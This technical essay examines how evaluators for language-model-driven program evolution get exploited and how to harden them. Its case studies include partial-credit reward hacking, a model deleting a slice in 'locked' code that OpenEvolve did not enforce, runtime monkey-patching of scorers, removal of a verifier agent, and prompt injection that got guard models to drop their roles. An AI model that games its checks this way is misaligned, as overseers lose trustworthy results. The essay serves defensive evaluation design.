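A program that leaves out work wins if its schedule shrinks by a larger proportion than its work does. For the 3-transaction program, the left side is 0.21 and c is 0.01, so it loses heavily. For the 255-transaction program, the left side is 0.88 and c is 0.85, so it loses narrowly. It would have won with a makespan of 192 instead of 200.

This rule removes the obvious exploit, but its main weakness is that it can still reward small omissions. Suppose a program takes the best complete schedule and drops one transaction, which shortens the makespan from 227 to 226. It receives 299/300 of the 4,405 points for that makespan, or about 4,391, which is five points more than the complete schedule scores. Dropping a transaction that holds up several others could save far more than one unit of time. A search could therefore start from a valid schedule and drop the transactions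 that cause the most delay one by one. The score would rise at each step, so the exploit would look like ordinary progress.

PRISM's score shows partial credit failing in practice. It adds the share of requests served, which is at most 1, to the reciprocal of a load measure that should be low. Good programs score about 26. A program that serves 2% of requests loses only 0.98 points for skipping the rest, and can make up for that by lowering the load measure by about 4%. The penalty for skipped work was tiny compared with the gain, which is why so many runs ended with such a program as the top scorer.

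*CORAL* fixed this with a worst-case penalty that counts each failed placement as a load of 1,000,000, compared with a normal load of about 0.04. If the evaluator averages 50 cases, one failure raises the average to about 20,000 and makes the second term negligible, so the penalty works almost like a gate.

Its repair to the load-balancing task penalizes dropping an expert but does not forbid it. The evaluator puts the dropped expert's entire load on one processor slot, which severely lowers the score of a program that drops busy experts. A program could still gain by dropping a rarely used expert and giving its slot to a copy of a busy one. Cheng and colleagues had prevented this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

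### Keeping the guidance without the exploit

Soft penalties are safe when a program gains nothing by breaking the rule. In the search for 593 touching spheres, the number of spheres was fixed and the score measured only their overlaps, so a program could not raise its score by letting the spheres overlap more. When a score combines a penalty with a reward for something else, a program can score higher by breaking the rule to get more of the reward.

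An evaluator can avoid the trade by scoring every invalid program below every valid one. For transaction scheduling, it could give an incomplete schedule the score c − 1, where c is again the fraction of transactions placed, and leave the formula for complete schedules alone. The 3-transaction program would get −0.99 and the 255-transaction program −0.15, while any complete schedule scores above zero. The score would still reward placing more transactions, but it would no longer depend on the speed of an incomplete schedule, which the exploits used.

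Under this arrangement, selection will rarely choose an invalid parent once the population contains a few valid programs, so the search can't easily pass through a flawed program on the way to a better valid one. It is unclear how much this matters in general. Cheng and colleagues found that repairing failed programs sometimes helped: one SQL-related program that had timed out after 600 seconds became the best of its run after a repair cut its time to 2.6 seconds. This shows that fixing failed programs can help, but not that rewarding them would. In their comparison of frameworks, ShinkaEvolve, which breeds only from correct programs, gave the best result in eight of 20 cases, and OpenEvolve, which has no such restriction, did so in nine. The two frameworks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the restriction does little harm.

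The Heilbronn results also suggest that a strict evaluator doesn't prevent a search from improving once it has a valid program to start from. When Haiku wrote independent programs for that task, the evaluator rejected all but 1,612 of 8,000 as invalid. Yet evolution had its largest advantage over sampling on Heilbronn, with both GPT-5 mini and Haiku.

If a problem does need a route through invalid programs, the evaluator can return a soft score to guide the search and a separate count of violations. One of Bäuerle and colleagues' mathematicians asked for this: "I need the best score that has no violations". The final program is then valid, as long as the count covers every invariant. But invalid programs with high soft scores can still become parents during the search and use up the run.

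## Testing candidates in stages

Running every test on every candidate is slow, and most candidates in a search are useless. Designers therefore often start with tests that need little compute. In an *evaluation cascade*, each test needs more compute or is harder than the last, and a candidate reaches the next test only if it does well enough on the earlier ones.

Novikov and colleagues describe an optional cascade for testing candidates in AlphaEvolve. The system first runs each new candidate on a small scale to catch faulty programs. It then tests the candidate on the main test cases, which the user has grouped by difficulty, and starts each group only if the results on all the earlier groups were promising enough.

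The team used a cascade in the search for faster matrix multiplication. Each candidate was a procedure for finding multiplication algorithms, and the evaluator ran it on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. The score reflected the fewest multiplications the procedure reached for each size and how often it reached that number.

### What a cascade saves

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates and has three tests, which take 1, 60 and 3,600 seconds. If 30% of candidates pass the first test and 10% of those pass the second, the costs are:

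| Test | Candidates | Seconds each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Second | 3,000 | 60 | 180,000 |
| Third | 300 | 3,600 | 1,080,000 |

The total is 1.27 million seconds, or about 353 hours. Running the last test on every candidate would take 10,000 hours, 28 times as long.

The 60-second test accounts for most of the time saved. Without it, 3,000 candidates would reach the last test, and the total would be 10.8 million seconds. Dropping the one-second test instead would raise the total only to 1.68 million seconds, provided the 60-second test also rejects everything the one-second test rejects. In general, a test that takes c seconds and passes a fraction p of candidates saves time when run before a test that takes L seconds if c + pL < L, that is, if c < (1 − p)L.

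Pass rates can change during a search. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tools. Their cascade tested each program on 60 of 300 tasks, and on the rest only if it met a threshold set at the top quarter. If a quarter had passed, the cascade would have used 40% as much evaluation as testing every program on all 300 tasks. In runs with AdaEvolve it used 56%, which implies that about 45% passed, assuming that the evaluator reused the first 60 results. More than a quarter probably passed because an improving search keeps producing programs that beat most earlier ones. If the second pass rate in the example above rose from 10% to 45%, the total would roughly quadruple, to 5.05 million seconds.

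### OpenEvolve's cascade in practice

OpenEvolve users turn on the cascade with the `cascade_evaluation` setting. Sharma recommends it for saving money by filtering out bad programs early. An example configuration in a copy of OpenEvolve gives the first stage 30 seconds and the full evaluation 120.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes CacheCraft, a project that used OpenEvolve's cascade. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token in a cache. CacheCraft searched for rules that decide which tokens to discard. The cascade first checked that a candidate's code would load. In the main run, the next stage tested the candidate on 2% of a benchmark, and candidates that scored above a threshold were then tested on a separate 5%.

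The 2% stage took 60 to 90 seconds, and the 5% stage took 300 to 450. Only about 12% of programs got past the 2% stage. At the midpoints of those ranges, the cascade took an average of 75 + 0.12 × 375 = 120 seconds per candidate, compared with 375 seconds if every candidate had gone straight to the 5% stage. The cascade therefore cut evaluation time by a factor of about three. The saving is much smaller than in the earlier example because the 2% stage took a fifth as long as the 5% stage. The model also needed about 30 seconds to write each program, and a cascade does not reduce that time.

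### Google's three tiers

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three tiers that check different things: validation, verification and evaluation.

Validation checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main logic. Customers can also add code-quality and compliance tests here. If a program fails, the harness skips the other tiers and returns a large flat penalty, such as −10^12.

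Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and tests whether it behaves correctly. The harness reports the share of tests passed, which counts towards a soft penalty.

The evaluation tier measures what the customer wants to improve, such as speed or memory use. It may measure this directly, estimate it by simulation or, for machine-learning tasks, test the program on held-out data. Only programs that are "both syntactically safe and algorithmically correct" are supposed to reach this tier.

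### Saving compute and catching exploits

An exploit has to pass every stage to finish the cascade, but a later stage makes the evaluator more robust only if it checks something that the earlier ones miss. Testing on more inputs reduces noise and overfitting but does not correct errors in the scoring rule.

CacheCraft's stages shared such an error. In two later runs, the task was to discard most of the cached tokens. The starting program sorted the tokens by importance and returned the last k. The language model removed the step that selected the last k, so the program returned every token. None of the stages checked how many tokens the program kept, and a program that keeps everything answers questions well. On the full benchmark, the winning programs of both runs scored 95.6 when told to discard 88% of tokens, compared with 95.7 without compression.

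The gap was suspiciously small, so the team inspected the programs. They then added a check on the number of tokens at every stage. A fourth or fifth stage with more benchmark questions would only have made the exploit look more reliable. With the missing step restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.5 of the best rule the project had found.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) shows how a stage that takes very little compute can prevent this kind of failure. Its search evolved programs that shorten prompts. The first stage ran each program on two samples, without calling a language model, and rejected any program whose output was empty, was not text or fell outside the target range of compression, so a program that returned its input unchanged would fail at once. The next stage tested the surviving programs on a sixth of the samples, and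 the last tested the most promising of those on the full set.

### Good candidates that start slowly

A cascade can also reject a candidate that would have done well on the last test. The risk is greatest when the early test is a shortened version of the real task. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search for reinforcement-learning algorithms with three levels of testing. The first trains a model once for 50,000 steps, the second trains two models for 200,000 steps each, and the third trains three for a million steps each. A third-level test uses 60 times as many steps as a first-level one and takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours. The first test may reject an algorithm that learns slowly at first but would end up ahead with more training.

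*RLDISCOVER* always promotes the best candidate of each round to the second level until the quota runs out, even if that candidate misses the threshold. Candidates can therefore still advance through the cascade when the threshold is too strict, but the rule doesn't help a candidate that starts slowly and ranks low in its round.

Luo and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a cascade loses. They ran three searches of 80 proposals on each of four benchmarks and scored the winners on tasks the searches had not used.

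| Search method | Average score, cascade | Average score, full testing | Cost of cascade relative to full testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.695 | 0.697 | 55% |
| AdaEvolve | 0.701 | 0.709 | 56% |

The averages fell only slightly, but individual benchmarks varied more. With AdaEvolve, the cascade lowered the score from 0.884 to 0.820 on DROP, a reading test, and raised it from 0.773 to 0.792 on HoVer, a fact-checking test. With three runs each, either difference could be due to chance. These results may also overstate how well a cascade would work in searches like *RLDISCOVER*'s, because 60 tasks out of 300 are a direct sample of the final test, while a short training run is not a sample of a long one.

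### What score a stopped candidate keeps

A cascade's designer also has to decide how to rank the candidates it stops. Suppose the first stage has easy tests and a threshold of 0.80, and the second has hard tests. Candidate A scores 0.79 on the easy tests and stops. Candidate B scores 0.85, continues, and gets 0.60 on the hard tests. If the population stores each candidate's latest score, A ranks above B only because A never took the hard tests. The search would then favour programs that score just below the threshold.

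CacheCraft avoided this by admitting only programs that had completed the second stage to the population. Each program's fitness was 0.25 times its first-stage score plus 0.75 times its second-stage score, so every program was scored on the same two tests. Including the first-stage score carries over some luck, since a program that just passed a small test was probably a little lucky on it.

According to Google Cloud, its AlphaEvolve service ignores programs that get a large negative score for failing validation, as well as programs for which the evaluator returns no score. But a program that fails some verification tests keeps its partial credit, so it can still become a parent.

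*RLDISCOVER* decides whether to promote a new candidate by comparing its low-level score with the current leader's low-level score, even though the leader also has a higher-level score.

Luo and colleagues measured the harm from mixing scores. They replayed 24 searches in which every program had run all 300 tasks, as if only the first ten programs had done so. They scored each later program on the same 60 tasks, chosen because programs' results varied most on them. These tasks were not typical, so an average over them wasn't comparable with an average over all 300.

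The replay scored the later programs in two ways, by their plain average over the 60 tasks and by using a statistical model to predict each program's results on the remaining 240, which put every score on the 300-task scale. Both methods ranked programs about equally well overall, with rank correlations of 0.865 and 0.862 with the full results. But the plain averages were worse for picking the ten best programs so far, with picks that fell short of the true top ten by 0.0102 on average, compared with 0.0043 for the predicted scores. A small bias between groups hardly changes the overall ranking, but it can fill the top of the population with programs from the wrong group.

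Giving all the partly tested programs the same tasks also helped. If two programs A and B run the same k randomly chosen tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 cov(A, B)) / k,

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of their scores on single tasks. If they run different tasks, the covariance term disappears. Related programs tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so that term can be large. For two programs that each solve 70% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the typical error in the difference over 60 tasks is 3.7 percentage points with shared tasks and 8.4 with separate ones.

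Luo and colleagues built these ideas into a method called EvalAlloc. After the search, it also retests the candidates in rounds of up to 300 tasks, dropping the weaker ones after each round. EvalAlloc's winners averaged 0.708 with ShinkaEvolve and 0.723 with AdaEvolve, slightly above full testing, at about half the cost. Without this retesting, the ShinkaEvolve average fell to 0.691. The results suggest that much of the full testing was unnecessary, but the gains over full testing are too small compared with the spread between runs to show that testing less is better.

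### A verifier that AlphaEvolve made faster

Besides running a slow evaluator less often, a team can try to speed it up. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, sped up their evaluator while using AlphaEvolve to show that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. In one of these problems, MAX-4-CUT, the goal is to divide a graph's vertices into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups.

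Their proofs use *gadgets*, small graphs that translate a constraint from a problem already known to be hard into the new problem. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem, but scoring one by brute force means trying all k^m ways to divide its m vertices into k groups. The largest gadget in their MAX-3-CUT proof has 14 vertices, which gives 3^14 (about 4.8 million) divisions, while their MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 vertices, which gives 4^19 (about 275 billion).

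The team asked AlphaEvolve to write a faster verifier. It scored each candidate verifier by the largest graphs it could handle in an average of one second or less, using synthetic graphs from 20 random models. The easiest way to make a verifier fast is to let it give wrong answers, so the team added two checks. One compared the verifier's answers with known answers for the synthetic graphs, and the other asked a separate language model whether the code was correct. Each check alone let incorrect verifiers through. The team inspected the results by hand and found that the two together were enough.

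For larger graphs, brute force was too slow to supply the known answers, so the team took them from earlier evolved verifiers that had passed both checks. This could have carried errors from one verifier to the next. If an earlier verifier was wrong about some graph, the comparison would have rejected a correct successor and accepted one with the same mistake.

The final verifiers were about 10,000 times faster than brute force on the final gadgets. The verifier for three groups moved most of the computation into a highly optimised numerical routine. The verifier for four groups used branch and bound, which skips sets of divisions once it can show that none of them beats the best one found so far. It still took about a second on a 19-vertex gadget, so brute force would probably take nearly three hours, which is far too slow for a search but acceptable for a single final check.

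Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan report in *AI as a research partner* (2025) that they verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm, so the theorems don't depend on the evolved verifiers. A bug in a fast verifier could still have made the search overlook a better gadget, because the final check covered only the gadgets the search had kept.

For MAX-4-CUT, the team used the new gadget to prove that getting within a factor of 0.987 of the best division is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. This improves on the previous figure of 0.9883, since a lower figure is a stronger result. For MAX-3-CUT, the team lowered the best gadget-based figure from 0.9853 to 0.9649, though a different kind of proof had already reached 0.941.

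### Proxy evaluators that change during the search

Some evaluations can't be made much faster without losing accuracy. *Janus* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a large data-centre network whose simulation takes 11 to 27 hours. In such cases, a search can use a *proxy*, a fast program or model that predicts the result of the slow evaluation.

A proxy that never changes is easy to exploit. Liu and colleagues show this with a protein that glows green, using other researchers' brightness measurements of many variants. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein and used its predictions to guide a search. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

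Their system, Janus, has the language model write and revise proxies during the search. Each proxy is an ordinary program, with equations and conditions that reflect what the model knows about the subject. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in it to the results of real evaluations. The system works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes new candidates, starting from parents that have passed a real evaluation.
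2. Several proxies score each candidate. A proxy counts for more if its past recommendations among similar programs turned out well.
3. Janus sends candidates to the real evaluator according to their predicted quality, the uncertainty of the prediction and how different they are from earlier programs. It also sends some candidates without ranking them, in case all the proxies are wrong about them.
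4. A candidate enters the population only if the real evaluator finds it valid, and it enters with its real score.
5. Janus uses the new results to update the proxies' weights and, after each batch, to refit them. At intervals the model writes new proxies.

Janus keeps the proxies that are best at identifying the top few programs, even if their predictions are less accurate on average.

Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five design tasks, with three runs for each method. They compared it with a search without proxies, which sent every candidate to the real evaluator. The table gives the number of real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies eventually achieved.

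| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average reduction was 59.1%, but it ranged from 17% to 83%, and the two largest reductions came from tasks where even the ordinary search needed fewer than 30 evaluations. Janus also finished with a better program on all five tasks. But it used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation, which is worthwhile only if real evaluations take a lot of time or compute.

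Revising the proxies seems to improve results. Without revision, the final improvement over the starting program fell from 656% to 430% on the wavelength task and from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task. A standard statistical proxy, which predicted scores from the similarity of programs' code, did worse than no proxy on four of the five tasks. Janus's performance also depends on the model that writes the proxies. With a weaker model on the battery task, Janus was behind the ordinary search on average over the run, although it finished ahead.

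A bad prediction in Janus can waste a real evaluation or delay a good candidate, but it can't put a false score into the population. This doesn't protect against errors in the real evaluator, which is itself a simulation in all five tasks. For the battery task, it simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and then predicts how long the battery will last, whereas testing a physical battery for 100 cycles takes about four days. A charging plan that exploits an error in the simulation would pass Janus's real evaluation.

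## Limits on what the search may rewrite

A candidate program that could edit its evaluator could replace the scoring function with one that always returns a high score, so it would not need to exploit flaws in the original. Program-search systems therefore let the language model change some parts of the code and keep the rest fixed.

### Where the systems draw the line

In FunSearch, the model writes only the body of one function, and the program around it is fixed. AlphaEvolve lets users make much more of a codebase editable. The user puts the comment `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` above each part that the model may change and `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` below it. The code between the markers is the first version of the solution. It has to be complete, but Novikov and colleagues note that it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The code outside the markers connects the evolved parts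 to the `evaluate` function. In their image-classification example, `evaluate` is in the same file as two editable blocks, so only the markers separate the scoring code from the code being evolved.

The cloud version of AlphaEvolve rejects programs with malformed markers, such as a block with no end or one block inside another. By default, the model sees only the editable block. Users can add the fixed code outside it to the prompt, which Google Cloud's API reference recommends for complex structural reasoning. This may also reveal gaps in the checks to the model, although a search can find them by trial and error without seeing the fixed code.

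Someone has to decide where to put the markers that enclose the editable code. In the circle-packing example from Google Cloud's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, the editable block contains the function that places the circles and the helper that computes their radii. The block returns the centres, the radii and the sum of the radii. Evolved code produces all three, so a sound evaluator has to check the radii and add them up itself.

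A language model can also place the markers, as one did in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) for a program that divides geographic data into regions. The model enclosed the partitioning loop, the merging step and their helper functions, and left the data loading and the code that computes the metrics outside. That was a sensible choice, but one success is weak evidence of how often a model would get it right.

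### What a locked evaluator cannot prevent

According to the tutorial, the markers mean that Google's Gemini model "cannot change how a candidate is scored". Candidates can still exploit mistakes in the locked scoring code, so the tutorial goes too far when it also describes the markers as a contract that "lets the search optimize a recipe without gaming the metric". Bäuerle and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, yet some of its candidates exploited that function by returning an unexpected type of object. The schedules that left out transactions and the polygons with clustered vertices also got their high scores from unaltered scoring code.

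Locking the text of a file also doesn't protect the program while it runs. In Python, code can replace functions that belong to other code in the same process. A candidate could swap the library function that the evaluator uses for addition with one that returns a larger number, without changing the evaluator's file. The tutorial runs candidates with Python's `exec()`, which on its own executes code in the calling program's process. The evaluator is therefore exposed unless the sandbox blocks such changes. Running candidates in a separate process that returns only plain data, the remedy for unexpected types, also stops them from replacing the evaluator's functions.

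### The cache-eviction study

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, published in August 2026, describes one exploit in editable code and another in code that was supposed to be locked. Each of CacheCraft's rules for discarding cached tokens has two functions. `score_tokens` rates the tokens, and `select_tokens_to_keep` returns the positions of the k best, where k is the number of tokens the cache may hold.

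The selection function ends by calling `argpartition`, which puts the positions of the k highest scores last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those positions. For example, if five tokens score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 and k is 2, `argpartition` can return the positions 2, 0, 4, 3, 1 (counting from 0), and the slice keeps 3 and 1.

In two of four 500-iteration runs, the model deleted the slice, which produced the programs described earlier that kept every token. The slice was only five characters long, but it was the only code that made a program discard anything, and the surrounding code accepted every position it received.

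For a longer run, the team used a starting program with a much smaller editable block containing only the scoring expression. The selection function was outside the markers, and the file included a comment to that effect. The run lasted 1,500 iterations, and its rules had to discard 83% of the tokens. The table shows the best program at two points in the run. The fitness is the weighted average of the two test scores that CacheCraft used for selection.

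| Iteration | First test | Second test | Fitness | Locked selection function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,073 | 90.51 | 90.70 | 90.65 | intact |
| 1,264 | 96.06 | 95.61 | 95.72 | slice deleted |

The program from iteration 1,073 was a real advance. It combined the same three attention signals as the project's best rule, which scored 91.2, although the search had started from a different set of signals. The program from iteration 1,264 again scored as well as an uncompressed cache. The team inspected its code and found that the model had removed the slice from the locked function.

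The markers failed to stop the edit because OpenEvolve, at least in the version the team used, does not enforce them when it applies edits. Its default prompt contains an instruction to suggest improvements to the program and the format for edits, but does not mention the markers, so the comment in the file was the model's only indication that part of the program was off limits. Earlier in the same run, edits on one island also cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5.

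The team reported the program from iteration 1,073 as the result of the run and discarded the later one. The search had not kept the earlier program, so a user who took the final winner would have got the exploit. The earlier program was valid partly by luck, since its ancestors had preserved the locked code "by accident". The team had planned three runs, but two stalled before saving any results, and each run took seven days, so the team had no time to repeat them. They therefore treat the result as suggestive.

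Checking the number of returned positions would have caught the exploit in all three runs. Enforcing the markers would have prevented it only in the longest run, because the other two allowed the search to edit the selection function.

### Making the boundary hold

CacheCraft recommends that the prompt tell the model which code it may edit, and that the software that applies edits reject any edit to text outside the markers.

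If the line an edit is meant to replace occurs in both the locked and the editable code, software that replaces the first match may change the locked copy. The software should therefore look for the line only inside the editable block. It should also compare the locked code with the user's original, because a comparison with the parent program would miss any change the parent already contained.

A simpler method is to take only the editable block from each candidate and insert it into a clean copy of the original program. This discards any change to the locked text before evaluation. CacheCraft extracted the blocks from its stored programs for a later analysis, so this method would have been feasible during the search.

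A locked function may not be the one that runs, even if its text is unchanged. When a Python file defines two functions with the same name, the later definition replaces the earlier one. If the editable block comes after the locked selection function, the model can write a new `select_tokens_to_keep` inside the block, and the program will use that version. Putting the locked code last prevents this, but evolved code could still replace the function while the program runs.

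The FunSearch design avoids most of these problems. If CacheCraft used it, the candidate would return only a score for each token, and the evaluator would select the top k in its own process. The candidate could still give bad tokens high scores, but it could not cause more than k tokens to be selected. CacheCraft's smaller editable block was meant to divide the work this way, but the selection function remained in a file that the model could edit.

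The team also suggests using a model that reasons before it answers, because they think it would be more likely to respect an unenforced boundary. They did not test this, and their long run used a moderate-sized model with reasoning turned off. A more capable model may obey instructions better, but it may also be better at finding exploits, as the stronger model was in Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing runs.

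### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

A model can change a program by editing a few lines or by rewriting the whole file. When it rewrites the file, it has to reproduce all the code that should stay the same, so it can remove a check by leaving it out.

Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that whole-file rewrites made exploits significantly more frequent and more subtle than small edits did. They give two examples:

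- In PRISM, a rewrite deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit. The program then caught the error caused by the missing variable and carried on, so the limit no longer applied.
- In Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes for the data. A rewrite allowed it to leave out some of the data, which produced the false 90% saving.

These cases show how a rewrite can remove a constraint. The PRISM program is easy to miss because its error handling looks like ordinary caution. But Cheng and colleagues do not report how many exploits occurred with each method, so the claim about frequency is based on their experience. They used language models to classify failures in 420 search records, but the published categories have no counts and do not separate edits from rewrites.

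Cheng and colleagues also assume that small edits cannot reach code outside the editable block, where they say the memory limit could have been placed to protect it. CacheCraft's long run shows that small edits in OpenEvolve can reach that code unless something enforces the block's markers. *ShinkaEvolve* describes a system that allows full rewrites but automatically checks that locked blocks stay unchanged. Such a check would have protected a locked memory limit even in a full rewrite. Much of the benefit that Cheng and colleagues attribute to small edits may therefore come from enforcing the boundary.

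They also give an argument for edits that does not depend on the markers. Limiting the number of changed lines makes it harder to replace a large part of a program at once and keeps each program close to its parent, much as some reinforcement-learning methods limit how far a policy can move in one update. The limit would not have stopped the deletion of `[-k:]`, and many small edits can still add up to a complete rewrite over the generations.

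Small edits can miss some improvements that require changes in several places at once, because the intermediate versions may not work. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with edits and switching to rewrites when the search needs programs with a different structure. Before switching, the user should remove any code from the file that the search doesn't need to change. As a compromise, AlphaEvolve lets the model rewrite the whole editable block when the program is short or the change is large.

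It is unclear how much a search loses by using edits instead of full rewrites. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison of frameworks, ShinkaEvolve used full rewrites for 30% of its changes and did about as well as OpenEvolve, which used none. But the two systems also differ in other ways.

### How much code to open

The size of the editable area matters even when the system enforces its boundary. Cheng and colleagues tried three settings in a search for better teams of language-model agents that write software. The evaluator counted failures, such as poor coordination or faulty verification, and gave a team with F failures a score of 1/(1 + F). A separate benchmark measured how often the team completed its programming tasks.

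| What the search could change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting program) | 40% |
| Agents' definitions and how they communicate | 47% |
| Verification steps and the flow of communication | 53% |
| Number and types of agents | 30% |

In the last setting, the search removed the agent that verified the others' work. A team with no verifier cannot have verification failures, so the change removed a source of penalties even though it made the team worse. The search had permission to remove agents, so enforcing the boundary would not have helped. Keeping the verifier in fixed code would have prevented this exploit, but it would have ruled out any team that worked well without one.

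A search can find better programs with a smaller editable area. CacheCraft's original starting program gave the model a large editable area and 17 signals to choose from, but after 500 iterations the best rule scored 73.4 and used only signals from the starting rule. Another 500-iteration run, with a smaller editable area, reached 90.14. Its starting program also listed the useful signals as required inputs, so the improvement may have come from that change.

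Cheng and colleagues also found that giving the model too much access can waste iterations. When the Cloudcast prompt exposed the simulator's internals, the model adjusted details unrelated to finding routes. They recommend showing the model only the function to improve and the few helpers it needs.

### Supplying settings at run time

Another approach lets the model rewrite the whole program but overrides the important settings at run time. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used this approach in a search based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. The trained model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on.

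A candidate could reach the target without training a better model. It could train on the validation text or choose validation text that is easier to predict. It could use longer validation sequences, which give the model more context for each prediction. It could also change the loss function to return a smaller number.

The environment prevents these exploits by supplying its own training data, validation data, validation sequence length and loss function, whatever the candidate's code specifies, so it doesn't have to detect whether a candidate changed them. It also protects the masks that stop the model from seeing the words it has to predict or reading across document boundaries.

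These limits leave most of the program open to improvement. A search of about 900 programs with OpenAI's o3 cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds, mainly by storing some large matrices in a less precise number format.

But the overrides also rule out some genuine improvements. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that candidates cannot introduce new ways of calculating the loss. This excludes training objectives that help the model learn faster, as well as quicker implementations of the standard loss. Because the training data is fixed, candidates also cannot select more useful text to learn from.

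Jin and colleagues suggest that a future environment could check whether a candidate's loss function is equivalent to the standard one, which would allow faster implementations but still exclude new objectives. An evaluator could allow both by letting candidates train with any loss and using its own loss only for validation. A poor training objective would then produce a worse model. The evaluator would still need to protect the masks, since a model that can see the next word gets a very low validation loss under any formula.

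Run-time settings protect only what the designer thinks to include. For example, if a candidate reported its own training time, it could report less time than it used, even with the correct data and loss function.

These limits also don't correct a flawed score. Jin and colleagues' search scored each program by multiplying its average time per training step by its final validation loss, with lower scores better. This formula leaves out the number of steps. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds per step and reaches a loss of 3.28, for a score of 328. If doubling the number of steps lowers the loss to 3.15, the score improves to 315 although training takes twice as long. Unless something else fixes the number of steps, the search can favour slower training. The reported record avoids this problem because Jin and colleagues chose it by total training time from the programs that reached the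 target loss.

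## Judgement by language models and people

A program that counts the vectors in a cap set always gives the same set the same score. Other evaluators rely partly on a language model's or a person's judgement of a candidate or its output. A language model may give different answers to the same input. Its answer also depends on wording, so a candidate that supplies some of the text the model reads can influence its own score.

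A language model can play a character in the task candidates must solve, grade a quality that is hard to compute, or read candidates' code to look for exploits. People mostly work between runs, looking for exploits and repairing the evaluator.

### Models as part of the task

Georgiev and colleagues ran two experiments in which the programs AlphaEvolve wrote could call language models. In one, a guessing game, a program earned 1,000 units of play money for each hidden function it identified. It could buy the function's value at a point of its choice for 1 unit. It could also pay 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, or to ask anything of a second model that did not know it. The functions became more complicated as the game went on, and five wrong guesses ended the game.

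The early programs played as intended. They queried the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, passed the answers and some function values to the second model, and ran the search code it wrote.

The team tested each program on about a hundred functions so that a program could not win just by happening to suit a few of them. This took hundreds of model calls per program, so the team could afford only very cheap models. The oracle was instructed never to reveal the function, but some phrasings led it to restate the formula while answering. The search favoured the programs that got it to do this fastest.

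The team responded by limiting the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes". Each reply could then reveal at most one bit of information, whatever the model wrote. The earlier rule was only an instruction, like the comment in CacheCraft's file that marked the selection function as off limits.

The oracle was no more accurate under the new rule, and it often gave wrong answers about complicated functions. The second model did not always return good search code. The evolved programs beat a baseline that could not call models, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

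The other experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when the question is about Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

A player can always find the $110 by asking guards how they would answer a direct question about where it is. Suppose it is behind Door A. The liar would say "no" if asked directly whether it is there. If asked whether he would say "yes" to that question, he has to lie about his own answer, so he says "yes", which correctly points to Door A. The third guard either tells the truth both times or lies both times, so the method works on him too. The player asks about Door A first and, if the answer is "no", asks about Door B.

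AlphaEvolve soon found this strategy. The evaluator tested it on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards. The strategy earned an average of $83 because the models could not reliably follow the nested question. In the earlier notation, V was 110 and S was 83, so the evaluator underrated a perfect program.

Clearer phrasings raised the average to $93 and $94. One mistake that reduces a game's result from $110 to $0 lowers the 36-game average by about $3, so the $1 difference could be luck. Later programs used *prompt injection*, text that tries to override the instructions a model's operator gave it. They told the guard models, in various ways, to set their roles aside and answer truthfully. The average rose from $96 to $103 and then to the full $110.

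The last program is an exploit if the goal is to solve the puzzle. It relied on a direct question about Door B, which only the truthful guard would answer correctly if both guards followed their rules. The clearer phrasings seem genuine, since they would work equally well on guards who always followed their rules.

The evaluator was also less robust because it judged correct programs harshly. An exploit had to beat only about $94, the score of the best genuine program, instead of $110. Ordinary code could have applied the guards' rules exactly if candidates had stated their questions in a formal notation, but the experiment was meant to test programs that ask questions in English.

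### Models that grade a quality

Users sometimes care about a quality that they can recognise but not easily compute. Novikov and colleagues' white paper gives the simplicity of a program as an example. AlphaEvolve can use a separate call to a language model to grade such a quality. The user can add the grade to a candidate's other scores, or discard candidates that do not meet a criterion.

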